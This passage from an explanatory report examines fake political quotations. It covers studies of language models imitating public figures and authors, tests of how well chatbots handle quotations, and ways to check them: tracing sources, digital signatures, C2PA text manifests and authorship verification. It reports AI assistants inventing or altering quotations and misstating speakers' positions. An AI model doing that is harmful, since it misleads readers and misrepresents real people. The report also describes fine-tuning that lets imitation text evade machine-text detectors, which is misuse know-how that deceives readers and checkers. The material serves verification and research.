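- Some participants saw a question, the panellist's name and a single answer, either real or imitated. They rated how authentic, coherent and relevant it was.
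- Others saw the real answer and the imitation side by side and compared them.
- The rest saw a single answer along with the panellist's Wikipedia paragraph, and rated whether the answer "came from the speaker". As a control, the researchers gave some of these participants a real answer under the name and biography of a different panellist, chosen at random.

### How large the differences were

In a big survey, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so researchers also report an effect size, which measures how large the difference is. The 2024 version uses Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.66 means that a randomly chosen imitation outscores a randomly chosen real answer about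 68% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The 2026 version uses the rank-biserial correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the order of the ratings.

| Comparison (a positive figure favours the first item) | d (2024) | r (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation against real answer, shown singly | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Imitation against real answer, side by side | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Imitation against real answer, shown singly with biography | 0.28 | 0.25 |
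| Real answer under the right name against real answer under a wrong name | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Imitation against real answer under a wrong name | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The figure of 0.66 probably overstates how well the imitations would work as forgeries. Those participants rated whether the answer "is authentic", which some may have taken to mean sincere. When participants were asked whether the answer came from the speaker, which is much closer to what a checker wants to know, the effect was only 0.28, although the biography may also have affected this result. The side-by-side figure instead measures how far the comparisons leaned away from a tie. Together, the results suggest that readers found the imitations at least as believable as the real answers, and probably a little more so.

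In the control, participants gave real answers lower ratings under the wrong name, so they were considering whether the answer suited the person rather than accepting anything that supposedly came from the BBC. But a random swap can produce an obvious mismatch, such as a Conservative minister's answer under a Labour politician's name. The model avoided such mismatches because it had worked from the same one-paragraph biography that these participants were reading, which was enough to keep it from contradicting what they knew.

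Participants were no more confident when rating real answers than when rating imitations or misattributed answers. Ratings from participants who said they knew the speaker followed almost the same pattern, but these groups were too small to give statistically significant results. The experiment therefore can't show whether knowing a speaker for a long time helps. Someone who recognises a cabinet minister from television knows that minister's way of talking much less well than a Dunmere resident knows Mayor Pellow's after listening to the mayor for ten years.

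### When the imitation says something different

Participants who saw both answers also rated how similar the two were in content. They judged about half of the pairs dissimilar and about a third similar. These ratings were almost unrelated to the ratings of authenticity (a correlation of −0.16), so imitations that differed from the real answer did not seem less authentic.

Readers didn't notice when the content was wrong, even though the panellists had answered the same questions on national television. For invented statements, this matters more than the small advantage in authenticity, because it makes it easier to attribute to speakers things they never said. Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, told the University of Passau that this result was particularly troubling because it would let people misrepresent a speaker's point of view.

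Two answers can differ in content without expressing different opinions. For the 2026 version, the researchers read 50 of the 255 pairs that participants had rated as dissimilar. In 21 pairs, both answers addressed the question and differed in their arguments but not their positions. In another 16, one answer avoided the question, and in 14 of those it was the real panellist's. In the remaining 13 (26%), the imitation took a different position from the real panellist.

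Herbold and colleagues estimate from this that about 13% of all the imitations misstated the speaker's position. Because the estimate is based on only 50 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 19%. The estimate also assumes that the position was unchanged in every pair rated as similar. The model had guessed people's opinions from their biographies, sometimes wrongly, though nobody had asked it to misrepresent anyone. So someone with no wish to deceive could ask a model what Pellow would say about the swimming pool and end up circulating a view he doesn't hold.

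### Polished text against live speech

The comparison was arguably unfair, because the panellists were speaking live on camera and participants read transcripts, while the model produced tidy written prose. 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* quotes Steffen Herbold, who led the study, as conceding that the setting was "a bit unfair" on coherence. The difference between live speech and written prose probably explains much of the model's very large lead in coherence (d = 1.25 for answers shown singly) and some of its lead in relevance (d = 1.23).

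Some of that advantage may have carried over into the authenticity ratings, since people may be more willing to trust a well-made answer. The researchers ruled out answer length and spelling errors as explanations for the result, but they couldn't exclude every other feature of the text. A fairer test would compare imitations with statements that politicians had written or approved in advance, and the model's lead might then disappear.

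The objection is weaker against the finding that readers accept imitations. Participants knew that they were reading answers from a live debate, so unusually neat prose should have made them suspicious. They could also have noticed that the real panellists said "I think" far more often, while the imitations used a wider vocabulary, repeated many more words from the question, and more often turned verbs into nouns, as in "the closure of the pool" instead of "we closed the pool". A classifier told the two kinds of answer apart with 89% accuracy, and forensic tests of authorship also rely on patterns that readers miss.

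After learning that AI had written some of the answers, 248 participants left comments. Only seven wrote that the coherence of some answers had made them suspect AI, while 26 wrote that they couldn't tell AI and humans apart. Most participants had described themselves as familiar with AI.

GPT-4 Turbo fooled people without copying the panellists' way of speaking very closely. This is partly why the poor results Gupta and Ishihara got for imitations of Amazon customers are not very reassuring. Their test required a close match in writing style, but a reader who sees a plausible opinion under a familiar name may not demand one.

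Because people speak differently from how they write, an accurate transcript of a politician's rambling answer may look less genuine to a checker than a fake. If residents of Dunmere expect Pellow's remarks to read like a press release, they may doubt the ones he really made.

### Readers who have reason to be suspicious

Herbold and colleagues kept participants from suspecting anything, so the experiment doesn't show how convincing the imitations would be to suspicious readers. The researchers also let the model choose its position on each question. A forger usually wants the speaker to say something specific and damaging, which may be harder to make believable. Answers shown under the wrong name were rated lower, which suggests that readers would doubt a statement far enough out of character. But a forger can often succeed by exaggerating a view or manner that people already associate with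 the speaker. Pellow is known for being blunt, so the remark about swimming in the sea only has to make him sound a little more callous than usual.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) tested readers who knew that a machine may have written the text. They asked 1,054 people to judge whether news texts came from a person or a machine and, separately, whether the news was legitimate or fake. Over 2,318 judgments, participants could not reliably tell machine-written text from human writing. This was true for all six models tested, including open-weight models small enough to run on an ordinary home computer.

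People who said they had relevant expertise were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Political orientation made no significant difference. Accuracy also fell after about 30 texts, which may matter for moderators who read hundreds a day. But participants judged only about two texts each on average, so this result must come from the small minority who judged more than 30.

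These were news texts, and readers did not have to recognise a particular person's voice. A suspicious reader of a political quotation has other ways to check it, such as remembering how the politician talks or searching for the quotation online. But telling people to look for machine writing did not, by itself, make them good at finding it.

### What fine-tuning changes

The *Question Time* imitations needed only an instruction and a short biography. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of 50 prize-winning authors measured how much more an imitator can achieve by fine-tuning a model. The researchers preregistered the study by filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as one they had predicted.

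The judges were 28 writers from leading US writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. To judge style, they read a genuine passage by the author and two imitations of it, one by a trained writer and one by a language model, and chose the imitation closer to the original in style and voice.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the machine's passage 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human's are 0.26 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is 2.85 ÷ 0.35, or about 8. An odds ratio can therefore make a preference sound stronger than it is, since these readers choose the machine's passage nearly three times as often as the human's.

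| Readers judging style | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Writers from writing programmes | 0.16 (chose the machine about 29% of the time) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The general readers are the better guide to how the public might react to a political fake. They had no significant preference on style even before fine-tuning, when the trained writers could see that the machine's imitations were worse. They also hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.58 for the trained writers. The general readers may therefore have split evenly because they had trouble judging style at all, which would still help a forger, and not because the imitations were as good as the human ones.

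For the fine-tuning, the researchers chose 30 living authors and divided their books into short passages. They had a model summarise each passage, then trained GPT-4o to recreate the passage from the summary. Given a new summary, the fine-tuned model wrote a new passage in the author's style. This would also suit a forger of political statements, who wants to choose what a statement claims and have the model write it in the speaker's style. Readers as a whole preferred the machine's style to that of the human imitators for 29 of the 30 authors. The cost, including generating 100,000 words of text, ranged from $25 to $276 per author.

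Some of this quality came from supervision. The researchers had the model try again when it copied the author's words or left out part of the summary, and they used a separate pass through GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward phrasing. A careful forger could do the same, but an automated operation like CopyCop might not. CopyCop published articles with the model's stray messages still in them.

Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for software to detect. Pangram, a commercial machine-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3%), and none of the human ones. GPTZero, a rival detector, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. With only 30 fine-tuned passages, Pangram's true detection rate for fine-tuned text could be several times higher than 3%, but the drop from 97% is far too large to be due to chance.

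The trained writers and the AI detector, Pangram, seem to have been responding partly to the same features. Before the models were fine-tuned, the writers tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, and clichés explained part of that link. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés, and the link largely disappeared. General readers had not marked down machine-like passages even before fine-tuning.

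### From novels to political statements

Much of this probably applies to politicians. One of the writers Chakrabarty and colleagues imitated had only two books. A senior politician's speeches could easily contain that much text, although a small-town mayor's might not.

But beating a human imitator is easier than passing for the author. Herbold and colleagues ran a more relevant test, comparing imitations with what the speakers had really said. The novelists were also known for distinctive voices, whereas aides write much of what politicians publish. A model trained on official speeches might learn to sound like the speechwriters, which would help more with faking a press release than an unguarded remark.

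A damaging quotation may be a single sentence, far shorter than the literary passages, so the forger has fewer chances to make a mistake and the reader has very little style to judge. But unlike a passage of fiction, a political quotation makes claims about the real world, so a reader can ask whether Pellow attended the meeting where he supposedly spoke, or how he voted on the pool.

In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) prompted three models to write thousands of tweets in the styles of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, without giving them examples. Classifiers easily separated these from the real tweets, mainly because the imitations were more predictable. The imitations also differed from the real tweets in emotional tone. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), both politicians' real tweets had a median score of 20. The three models' imitations of Obama had medians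 between 78 and 97. For imitations of Trump, the median was 76 for GPT-4o and 3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Alsadhan did not test whether human readers would notice these differences.

Fine-tuning appears to help here too. Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025), in *ParliaBench*, fine-tuned five small open-weight models on 447,778 speeches from the UK Parliament. They generated 27,560 new speeches with the original and fine-tuned versions and compared the results on 14 measures of language and political character. Of the 70 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant improvement. All five models became better at matching the expected position on the left-right spectrum, and four became better at matching the language of the right party, but some got worse on other measures.

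These gains reflect both what a speech argues and how it sounds, because the party measure compares a speech with the average of everything the party's members said in the data. Koniaris and colleagues also used only automatic scoring, and their models imitated parties, not individual members. Their results suggest that a forger could cheaply produce a believable speech for an unnamed Labour backbencher, but they don't show that voters would mistake it for their own MP's words.

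### How much weight to give a familiar voice

A familiar style is evidence that a statement is real only if real statements have that style more often than fake ones do. Suppose that 70 out of 100 real remarks by Pellow sound like him to a Dunmere resident, but only 35 out of 100 fakes do. The resident reads a new remark and, before considering its style, thinks it equally likely to be real or fake. If it sounds like Pellow, the odds that it is real become 70 to 35, a probability of about 67%. If a language model improves the fakes until 70 out of 100 sound like him, the odds become 70 to 70, and the resident learns nothing from the style.

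These numbers are invented, but the *Question Time* results are closer to the second case. Participants rated the imitations as slightly more believable than the real answers, so an answer that sounded right was, if anything, slightly more likely to be fake. Sounding right is therefore weak evidence that a statement is real, and it is weaker still when the statement is short or a forger has had enough material to fine-tune a model.

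A statement that sounds wrong deserves somewhat more attention, because participants did mark down answers that didn't suit the supposed speaker. Sounding wrong is a good reason to look for a recording or transcript, but it isn't proof of forgery, since people sometimes say surprising things and live speech often reads badly on the page. A resident who first thinks the remark about the sea is just what Pellow would say still needs to look for the recording.

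## Tracing a quotation to its source and authenticating genuine statements

Tracing a quotation to its source is the first check to make on any suspect remark, because it works the same way whether a language model, a political rival or a comedian made up the words. It needs only a search engine and some patience. A Dunmere resident who wants to know whether Mayor Pellow really told people to swim in the sea could proceed as follows:

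1. Find the earliest appearance. Search for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks, then for the speaker's name together with the subject, since people may have changed the wording as they passed it on. Put the results in date order and note which source each one credits.
2. Look for a recording, a transcript or a posting on a website or account that the speaker controls. Check the surrounding sentences too, because a real remark can mislead when someone cuts it short.
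3. Check the site of any outlet that the post names. Type the address by hand instead of following a link, which may lead to a counterfeit like the *France-Soir* page that carried Victor Cousin's name.
4. Ask the speaker's office whether the remark is real, and ask whoever organised the event.
5. Grade the result as confirmed, contradicted or no record found.

"Confirmed" means that a recording, a transcript or the speaker's own post contains the words. "Contradicted" means positive evidence against the quotation, such as a full recording of the meeting without the remark, or a trail that leads back to someone who made it up. "No record found" means that the search turned up nothing, and how much that matters depends on where the speaker supposedly spoke. If Dunmere's council films its meetings, a remark that isn't on the film almost certainly wasn't made there, whereas a real remark at a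 bus stop would leave no trace.

### Two quotations credited to Denzel Washington

On 10 October 2026, an X account posted a statement in which the actor Denzel Washington supposedly called Donald Trump braver and smarter than anyone he had ever met. *Fact Check* (2026), by the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, traces how it spread. Trump shared the post on his own network, Truth Social, on 12 October, and an Instagram account repeated the words that day, citing Trump's post as its source. The three posts could be mistaken for separate sources, but they all lead back to the original X post, which didn't say where or when Washington had spoken.

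Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for the actor's name and phrases from the quotation, and found no established outlet that had reported it. A famous actor's warm praise of a president would normally make news, so the lack of coverage is some evidence that the quotation was invented. The strongest evidence came from Alan Nierob, president of the firm that represents Washington, who had told the *Washington Post* that the quotation was "not real" and that he had no idea where it came from. The quotation therefore rates as "contradicted" on the scale above, although nobody had identified who invented it.

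In an earlier case, fact-checkers traced the quotation to its inventor. Another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026), from 2 September, examined an X post that quoted Washington as saying that ten minutes with the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez felt "like talking to a high school girl". A Google News search for the two names found nothing relevant. But three weeks before, Lead Stories had checked nearly identical remarks attributed to Sylvester Stallone, with the phrase "like listening to a high school girl".

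The Stallone version came from a Facebook page in a satire network run by Christopher Blair, who calls himself a liberal troll. The page carries the disclaimer "Nothing on this page is real." By 24 August, somebody had attributed the remarks to Washington and posted them without the disclaimer in a Facebook group for David Attenborough fans, along with a link to a clickbait site. A search for the exact phrase about "talking to" a high school girl could easily have missed the Stallone version, so the first step includes a looser search.

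Neither fake required AI, since anyone can make up a paragraph of praise in a few minutes and replace one actor's name with another in seconds.

### Where tracing fails

Tracing works badly for private remarks because they leave no record. If the post about the sea says that Pellow made the remark to a neighbour, a resident should expect a search to find nothing, whether or not Pellow said it. The best available evidence is then a witness whom the checker can name and question.

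Supposed leaks have the same problem, and a forger can call a fake a leak to explain why it has no official source. The speaker's office may refuse to comment, or deny a genuine document because it is embarrassing. A checker needs to see the document or find a news organisation that has seen it and explains how it established the document's origin.

A search for the exact words of a translated quotation can fail even when the remark is genuine, because translators often choose different words. The checker has to find the remark in the original language and then decide whether the translation is fair, since a translation can misrepresent what the speaker said.

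Denials and fact-checks also take time to appear. The false praise of Trump had been on X for two days when the *Washington Post* published the denial, and Lead Stories published its own check a week after that. A fake that appears on the evening before an election can affect the vote before anyone replies. Until someone does, a checker can honestly report only that no record of the statement was found.

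Some false quotations appear without anyone deliberately forging them. In June 2026, Techdirt's *hallucinations* page carried a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. Within two months, the site had quoted five EFF experts who don't exist, including one in an article about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan. After the EFF tried to contact the site, the site published an article quoting a fictional EFF executive director. The EFF blames the wider problem on publishers that generate news with AI to save money, though it could not establish how this site produced its articles.

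Checkers will find no good answer if they ask who would gain from such a quotation. The articles can also turn up in searches, where they look like independent reports of the statement. The number of sites carrying a quotation is therefore poor evidence that it is real, unless at least one traces it back to the speaker.

Even a quotation on a respected outlet's own site can be false. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of mishaps for the trade publication Press Gazette, records that the *New York Times* printed a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. A reader who checked the newspaper's site would have found the words there. Only a recording or transcript of what Poilievre did say could have exposed the mistake.

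### Asking an AI assistant

Many people will ask a chatbot about a quotation instead of searching for its source themselves. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. Chatbots can search the web quickly, but they also make up and alter quotations.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC measured how often AI assistants misquote people or attribute quotations to the wrong person. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to questions about the news, collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quoted words or in who had said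 them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which leaves roughly 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. Across all answers, 31% had significant problems with sources, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Gemini, at 72%, accounted for much of this.

Some of the quotations were invented. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a trade union and the city council in words that the BBC could not find anywhere. In the same answer, it changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a real quotation from the union's leader. This is style transfer within a quotation, because it kept her meaning but replaced her words. In another answer, ChatGPT attributed a remark by President Zelensky's economy minister to Zelensky himself, although the article it cited named the right speaker.

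The graders worked for broadcasters that have their own disputes with AI companies, and the assistants have probably improved since. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. But these were still the figures the EBU was citing in July 2026, according to Advanced Television, and more recent tests have measured factual errors in general more than errors in quotations. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

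An older experiment is closer to what a quotation checker does. In February 2025, for CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked which article each excerpt came from. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although the researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers.

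The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) claims that these numbers have not improved, but its evidence is the Forum AI study, which used different questions. Nobody appears to have repeated the Tow Center's test on current models. The original test is still a good reason to paste a suspicious phrase into an ordinary search engine first.

How a user words a question also matters a great deal. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. The researchers then gave four chatbots 100 questions that each contained a subtle falsehood. One question credited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, with a figure that the article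 attributed to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot could answer correctly by choosing "insufficient information".

| Chatbot | Noticed the falsehood | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On ordinary questions, the same four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96%. Suzgun and colleagues wrote the false questions to be difficult, so the table doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people in daily use, and the companies have released newer models since. But someone checking a quotation is quite likely to ask such a question by accident. "Where was Pellow when he told people to swim in the sea?" assumes that he said it, unlike "Is there any record of Pellow saying this?"

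Over 70% of the errors on ordinary questions arose because the chatbot had found the wrong page or failed to find the right one. When it found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer. A chatbot can therefore be useful for finding possible sources, if the user opens them and looks for the quoted words. Asking twice may also help. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but they credited sources inconsistently, and in a handful of cases their answers changed from one day to another.

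### How a digital signature works

Tracing starts after a quotation has spread. A speaker can provide evidence beforehand that a statement is genuine by attaching a digital signature, a number that only the speaker could have produced and that anyone can check.

Pellow's office creates a pair of linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a statement, a program calculates a hash, a fixed-length number that depends on every character of the text. The program then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. A reader's program calculates the hash of the text it received, uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature, and compares the two.

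A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature system, uses numbers small enough to check by hand. To compute the hash, the office numbers each letter by its place in the alphabet (a = 1, z = 26), adds these numbers up, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. "The pool will reopen in May" adds up to 282, which leaves a remainder of 18. The private key is 7, so the office raises 18 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 6, as the signature. The public key is 3. A reader raises 6 to the power of 3, which gives 216, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 18, which matches the hash.

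Now suppose that someone changes one word and leaves the signature alone:

| Text | Letter total | Hash of the text | Hash recovered from the signature | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pool will reopen in May | 282 | 18 | 18 | Yes |
| The pool will reopen in June | 293 | 29 | 18 | No |

To pass off the altered sentence, the forger needs a signature that gives 29 when checked with the public key. With numbers this small, the forger could try every possibility in a few minutes, and about one altered text in 33 would share the original's hash by chance. Real systems remove both weaknesses by using much larger numbers. SHA-256, a common hashing method, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and an RSA key typically has more than 600 digits.

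A real hash covers spaces and punctuation too, so the check fails even if an email program only changes the style of the quotation marks. A failed check shows that the text differs from the signed version, but not that anyone meant to deceive.

Readers also need to know whose public key they are using. A forger could create a pair of keys, sign the remark about the sea and publish the public key under Pellow's name. Signing systems usually deal with this through certificates, in which an organisation that readers already trust vouches that a key belongs to the person named.

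### Signing plain text

The best-known standard for attaching this kind of proof to published material comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Its *Content Credentials* specification describes a manifest, a signed record of an item's origin that reveals any later tampering. Manifests are usually embedded in picture, sound or video files, but a sentence pasted into a message has no file to hold one. C2PA suggests in its guidance for developers that manifests be kept in a separate online store for formats that cannot contain them.

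The current version of the standard, 2.4, also has three ways to attach a manifest to the text itself, and *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements them. A web page can include the manifest in its code or link to it there. Structured text, such as a computer program, can hold it in a comment or at the top of the file. For plain text, the software stores the manifest in invisible characters.

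These characters, called variation selectors, normally tell a device which form of the preceding character to display. There are 256 of them, which is also the number of values a byte (the basic unit of computer data) can have. The software can therefore represent each byte of the manifest with one invisible character and add the whole run to the text. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, the proof is meant to survive copying and pasting, and the standard recommends this method only where no other is feasible.

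Specialists in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, have objected to the method. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a briefing for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that the method uses valid characters in a way that Unicode's rules don't allow. They concede that the hidden run of characters is unlikely to interfere with searching or display, and suggest that the labelling duties in the EU's AI Act may have made the designers hurry. The dispute could affect ordinary users, because a website or messaging app that removes irregular characters would also remove the proof.

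The clearest evidence of use for text so far is software libraries like these two, which programmers can build into publishing systems. Newspapers and politicians' offices do not yet appear to sign plain text this way routinely, so a checker will seldom find a signature to verify.

Even when an announcement carries a signature in invisible characters, the version that reaches a reader often won't. Someone who copies a single sentence will usually leave those characters behind. If the copied passage does include them, the check still fails because the hash covers the whole announcement. A screenshot contains none of the hidden characters. Political quotations mostly spread as excerpts and screenshots, so readers would still have to trace the words back to the full signed statement.

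A valid digital signature on a politician's statement shows that someone with the politician's key signed that exact text. It doesn't show that the statement is true or that the politician wrote it, and a thief who stole the key could sign anything in the politician's name. Signatures let people vouch for a text, while watermarks identify text that a machine wrote.

A missing signature is only weak evidence that a statement is fake while most genuine statements are unsigned. If Pellow's office signed 5 of every 100 genuine statements, then among 100 real statements and 100 fakes, 95 real ones and all the fakes would be unsigned. A resident who initially thought a statement equally likely to be real or fake should still give it a 49% chance of being real after seeing that it was unsigned. If the office signed 95 of every 100, that chance would drop to about 5%. But signing would help only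 with written statements, and the line about the sea was supposedly spoken in a corridor.

### When the speaker calls a true report fake

If most genuine statements are hard to authenticate, politicians can also disown things they really said. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called recordings of his insulting remarks "phony, engineered tapes" even though experts had confirmed them. A denial from the speaker's office is therefore weaker evidence when the remark is damaging. Washington's representative was believable partly because the quotation had no identifiable origin. A checker who finds a recording should not drop the matter because the speaker calls it fake.

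The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a politician gains by falsely dismissing a true story as fake. Schiff and colleagues measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response from the politician, and others saw one, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while the other blamed the politician's opponents.

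Among participants who had read about the scandal, support for the politician rose by 0.17 standard deviations with the appeal to uncertainty and by 0.21 with the attack on opponents. In political psychology, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

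Video was much harder to dismiss. Two of the experiments showed some participants a clip of the remarks and gave others a transcript of it. Calling the clip a deepfake, a video faked with AI, did not significantly raise support for the politician in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, just after the midterm elections, the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The comparison with text isn't quite even, because participants who read the transcript saw the politician deny that the story was true, while those who watched the clip saw the more demanding claim that somebody had faked it.

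Participants may have backed the politician without believing the excuse. Most of the experiments found no clear change in belief in the scandal. In the last one, researchers asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 35%. Politicians who called the report fake also got more support than those who apologised, by 0.10 standard deviations. Their advantage over those who simply denied it was not statistically significant, so politicians may gain from denying a written report whether or not they mention fake news.

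The protection that video offered may have weakened since 2022, as convincing fakes have become familiar and cheap to make. Between the experiments of February 2021 and November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Wider use of signatures could also give politicians a new excuse. If Pellow signed all his official announcements, he could deny an unguarded remark by pointing to the missing signature. He would find it much harder to disown a signed announcement, unless he could persuade people that somebody had stolen his key.

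## Testing whether the named person wrote the words

Sometimes a checker finds no recording, transcript or denial, and has only the words to go on. Authorship verification compares those words with texts that the named person is known to have written. It looks for habits of language that writers seldom notice and impostors find hard to copy. Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie, emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The imitation failed under analysis because he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did, as Zeng and Nini recount in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026).

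The method needs a fairly long text, so it would work poorly on the remark about swimming in the sea. Suppose instead that an 800-word letter to a building firm appears online under Mayor Pellow's name, promising the firm the site of Dunmere's swimming pool. The person who posted it calls it a leak, and Pellow's office won't comment.

### How the comparison works

A checker, or more likely a forensic linguist, would proceed as follows:

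1. Collect texts that Pellow certainly wrote, of the same kind as the disputed letter and from about the same time.
2. Collect similar texts by other people, such as letters from other councillors.
3. Measure the same features of language in every text.
4. Work out how far the disputed letter is from Pellow's texts, and compare that with the usual distances between two texts by him and between his texts and other people's.
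5. Report a likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable this result is if Pellow wrote the letter than if somebody else did.

The known texts must be the same kind as the disputed one because people write differently in different situations. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023, revised September 2026) describes an experiment in which 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. A program trained on five of the topics identified the writer on the sixth 94% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 82% when it was trained on five genres and tested on the sixth. Style also changes with age. In a German test, the F1 score was 0.90 for pairs of texts written up to a year apart and 0.69 for pairs nine to ten years apart.

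One traditional measure, Burrows's Delta, uses very common words such as "and" or "which", because writers choose them without much thought and need them on every subject. For each word, the program takes the text's rate of use, subtracts the average rate across all writers and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called a z-score, shows how unusual the text's use of that word is. Delta is the average difference between the z-scores of two texts. Real analyses use a hundred words or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. These figures are invented, and the rates are per 1,000 words.

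| Word | Average rate (standard deviation) | Pellow's letters | z | Disputed letter | z | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 28 (4) | 36 | +2.0 | 26 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| which | 5 (2) | 1 | −2.0 | 6 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| but | 6 (2) | 9 | +1.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Delta is (2.5 + 2.5 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or about 2.3. If Pellow's real letters typically differ from each other by about 0.5, the disputed letter looks unlike his writing.

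Other methods count short sequences of characters or words, which also pick up spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases. Newer methods use a style embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text. Researchers train the network on many authors so that texts by one person get similar lists. They usually compare two lists, a and b, by cosine distance, 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|), which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. An embedding can capture patterns that researchers did not think to count, but it is hard to explain to a court or a newspaper's readers why the distance between two texts is large.

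Some methods include the comparison with other writers in the measurement. The "impostors" method checks whether the disputed text is closer to Pellow's texts than to a set of texts by other people. Nini, Halvani and Graner (2024) introduced another method, LambdaG, in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*. LambdaG builds one statistical model of the candidate's grammar and others from a reference population, then calculates how much better the candidate's model predicts the disputed text. It performed better than seven other methods in tests on twelve datasets.

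With all these methods, two texts can appear to share an author because they share a subject. Wang describes a program that rated how alike pairs of Reddit posts were. When posts by different authors could come from anywhere on the site, the program rated a same-author pair as more alike than a different-author pair 79% of the time. When the different authors were taking part in the same conversation, the figure fell to 58%, and guessing would give 50%. A forged letter about Pellow's pool will share vocabulary with his real letters about it, so the comparison texts should include other people's letters about the pool.

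### From a distance to a probability

A distance of 2.3 means little until the checker knows how often such a distance occurs. Suppose it occurs in 3 of every 1,000 comparisons between two genuine texts by Pellow, and in 300 of every 1,000 comparisons between a text of his and one by somebody else. The likelihood ratio is 0.003 ÷ 0.300, or 1/100, so the result is a hundred times more probable if somebody else wrote the letter than if Pellow did.

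To turn this result into the probability that Pellow wrote the letter, the checker also needs the odds from before the test. Perhaps it mentions a private meeting that did take place, and the checker considers the letter four times as likely to be genuine as not. Multiplying these odds of 4 to 1 by 1/100 gives 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 0.04 ÷ 1.04, about 4%.

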